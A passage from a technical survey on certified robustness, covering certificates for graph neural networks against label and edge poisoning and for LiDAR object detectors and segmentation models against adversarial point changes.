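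A single flipped label would also reach every network, so the natural defence against label poisoning is to divide the labels among the networks. This works well for large image datasets. With 50,000 training images divided into 1,000 groups, a vote among the networks can certify 50% of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* explains why the same approach fails on small graphs. Even with 40% of the nodes of Cora-ML labelled, dividing the labels into 281 groups leaves each network about four labels for seven classes. With only 80 groups, accuracy falls from about 79% to close to 40%. Dividing the edges into more than 50 groups leaves the subgraphs with almost no connections, so the networks resemble ones that ignore the graph.

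The proposed remedy, ST-GPA, fills in the missing information separately within each group. To add labels, it spreads the few known ones along the edges, trains a network on the result, and uses that network's most confident predictions as further labels. To add edges, it trains a model to predict which nodes are likely to be linked. Each group uses only its own labels or edges and the trusted node attributes, so one poisoned item still affects only one vote.

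The budget covers label flips and edge changes together. If 100 networks vote 70 to 30, the certificate covers 20 changes, for example 15 flipped labels and five edges. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports consistently stronger guarantees than plain division, with competitive accuracy. The method hashes attributes instead of node numbers, so renumbering the nodes leaves the groups unchanged, but the guarantee then holds only if the attacker cannot change any attributes. As with AuditVotes, the added edges make it harder to tell how much the vote depends on the original graph.

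Voting certificates assume the worst about each network. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate what training would produce from the flipped labels. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose training is a convex optimisation problem. Its score for node $t$ is

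$$\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where $y_i = \pm 1$ is the label of training node $i$, $\alpha_i$ is a weight that training determines, and $Q_{ti}$ measures the similarity of the two nodes from the network's architecture and the graph. The verifier replaces the training process by the equations and inequalities that its optimal weights satisfy. A mixed-integer programme then searches over all allowed label flips at once. If the predicted class stays ahead in the worst case, the prediction is robust, and otherwise the solution is an actual attack.

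In an experiment on the two largest classes of Cora-ML with 20 training labels, certified accuracy against a single flipped label was 79.1% for a PageRank-based network, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a network that ignores the edges. Edge changes cannot affect the last network, but it has poor robustness to poisoned labels.

With four flips, an attacker could change any single prediction of any of the networks. The collective certificate, which assumes the attacker must use the same four flips against all test nodes, still guaranteed more than 40% of the predictions for the graph networks whose results Sabanayagam and colleagues plot. For some architectures, this share barely fell between four and five flips, and the researchers could not explain why.

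The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network, they hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The programme needs three binary variables for every training label, which limits it to a few hundred labels.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found conditions under which the exact calculation takes polynomial time. They also used it to enlarge the certificates that voting gives. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2 and the leading class wins ties, which ordinarily certifies three label flips. If each of the eight networks needs at least five flips to change its vote, an attacker needs 20 flips to change four votes, so the certificate covers 19. On CIFAR-10, ten groups with these per-network flip counts gave a median certificate 26.5%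 larger than 1,000 groups without them. Graphs might benefit even more, since each network would have far more labels with ten groups than with 1,000.

### From single objects to whole scenes

Almost all the point cloud certificates in the preceding sections cover classifiers that assign one label to one object, already separated from its surroundings, centred and scaled. A self-driving car has to find the objects first. Its detector receives a scan of the whole street and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, size, orientation, class and confidence score. An attack can remove a car from the list, shift its box or add a car that does not exist.

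Such attacks remain effective. In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues tested four LiDAR detectors, two older and two recent, on the driving datasets nuScenes and Waymo. Shifting points reduced the average precision of CenterPoint, one of the older detectors, by 65.5% for cars in nuScenes. Deleting points reduced it by 15.1% and adding points by 3.9%. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, adding points reduced it by 21.9%. The recent detectors were more accurate on clean scans but as vulnerable as the older ones.

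Certificates for detectors cover much less. COMMIT adds Gaussian noise to the camera image and the laser scan, then takes the median of the detector's outputs. Moving the centre of the noise can shift the median only by a limited amount, which gives a range for the confidence score and for each coordinate of the box. From these ranges, Huang and colleagues calculate the smallest possible intersection over union with the true box.

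They certified the detection of a single car directly ahead in 62 simulated scenes. The table shows the certified share when the car can turn by any angle in the range.

| Detector | Input | Rotation | Confidence of at least 0.8 | Overlap of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Laser scan | ±20° | 0% | 100% |
| SECOND | Laser scan | ±30° | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Camera and laser scan | ±20° | 50.0% | 69.4% |
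| CLOCs | Camera and laser scan | ±30° | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Camera and laser scan | ±30° | 100% | 0% |

The smoothed SECOND detector also failed the confidence test in every scene under the simulated rotations, so its certified 0% is not due to a loose proof. Huang and colleagues also certified changes in the distance to the car, but not the added, deleted or individually shifted points of the LiDAR attacks. Their l2 proof also requires a fixed number of points, but the number a real scanner records rarely stays the same as a car turns.

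Segmentation assigns a label to every point. Guaranteeing 1,000 labels together with an error probability of 0.1% requires an error probability of 0.0001% for each. Points near the boundary between two objects, whose votes are close, would then need a very large number of samples. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes the usual solution for images, SegCertify, which abstains wherever the most likely label has a probability below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 and noise of 0.25, all remaining labels have a certified radius of 0.17. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still describes segmentation as less studied than classification, even for images.

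Fischer and colleagues applied this kind of smoothing to point clouds in 2021 to certify robustness to l2 changes and rotations about a fixed axis. Chu and colleagues later certified the division of objects into parts, such as the legs and seat of a chair. Their smoothed PointNet labelled 70.8% of the points correctly with a certificate for every rotation about the vertical axis, and 74.5% for twists of up to 180°. Each cloud had 64 points from a single object. In a street scan of 100,000 points, moving every point by only 2 cm would be a total l2 change of 6.3 metres.
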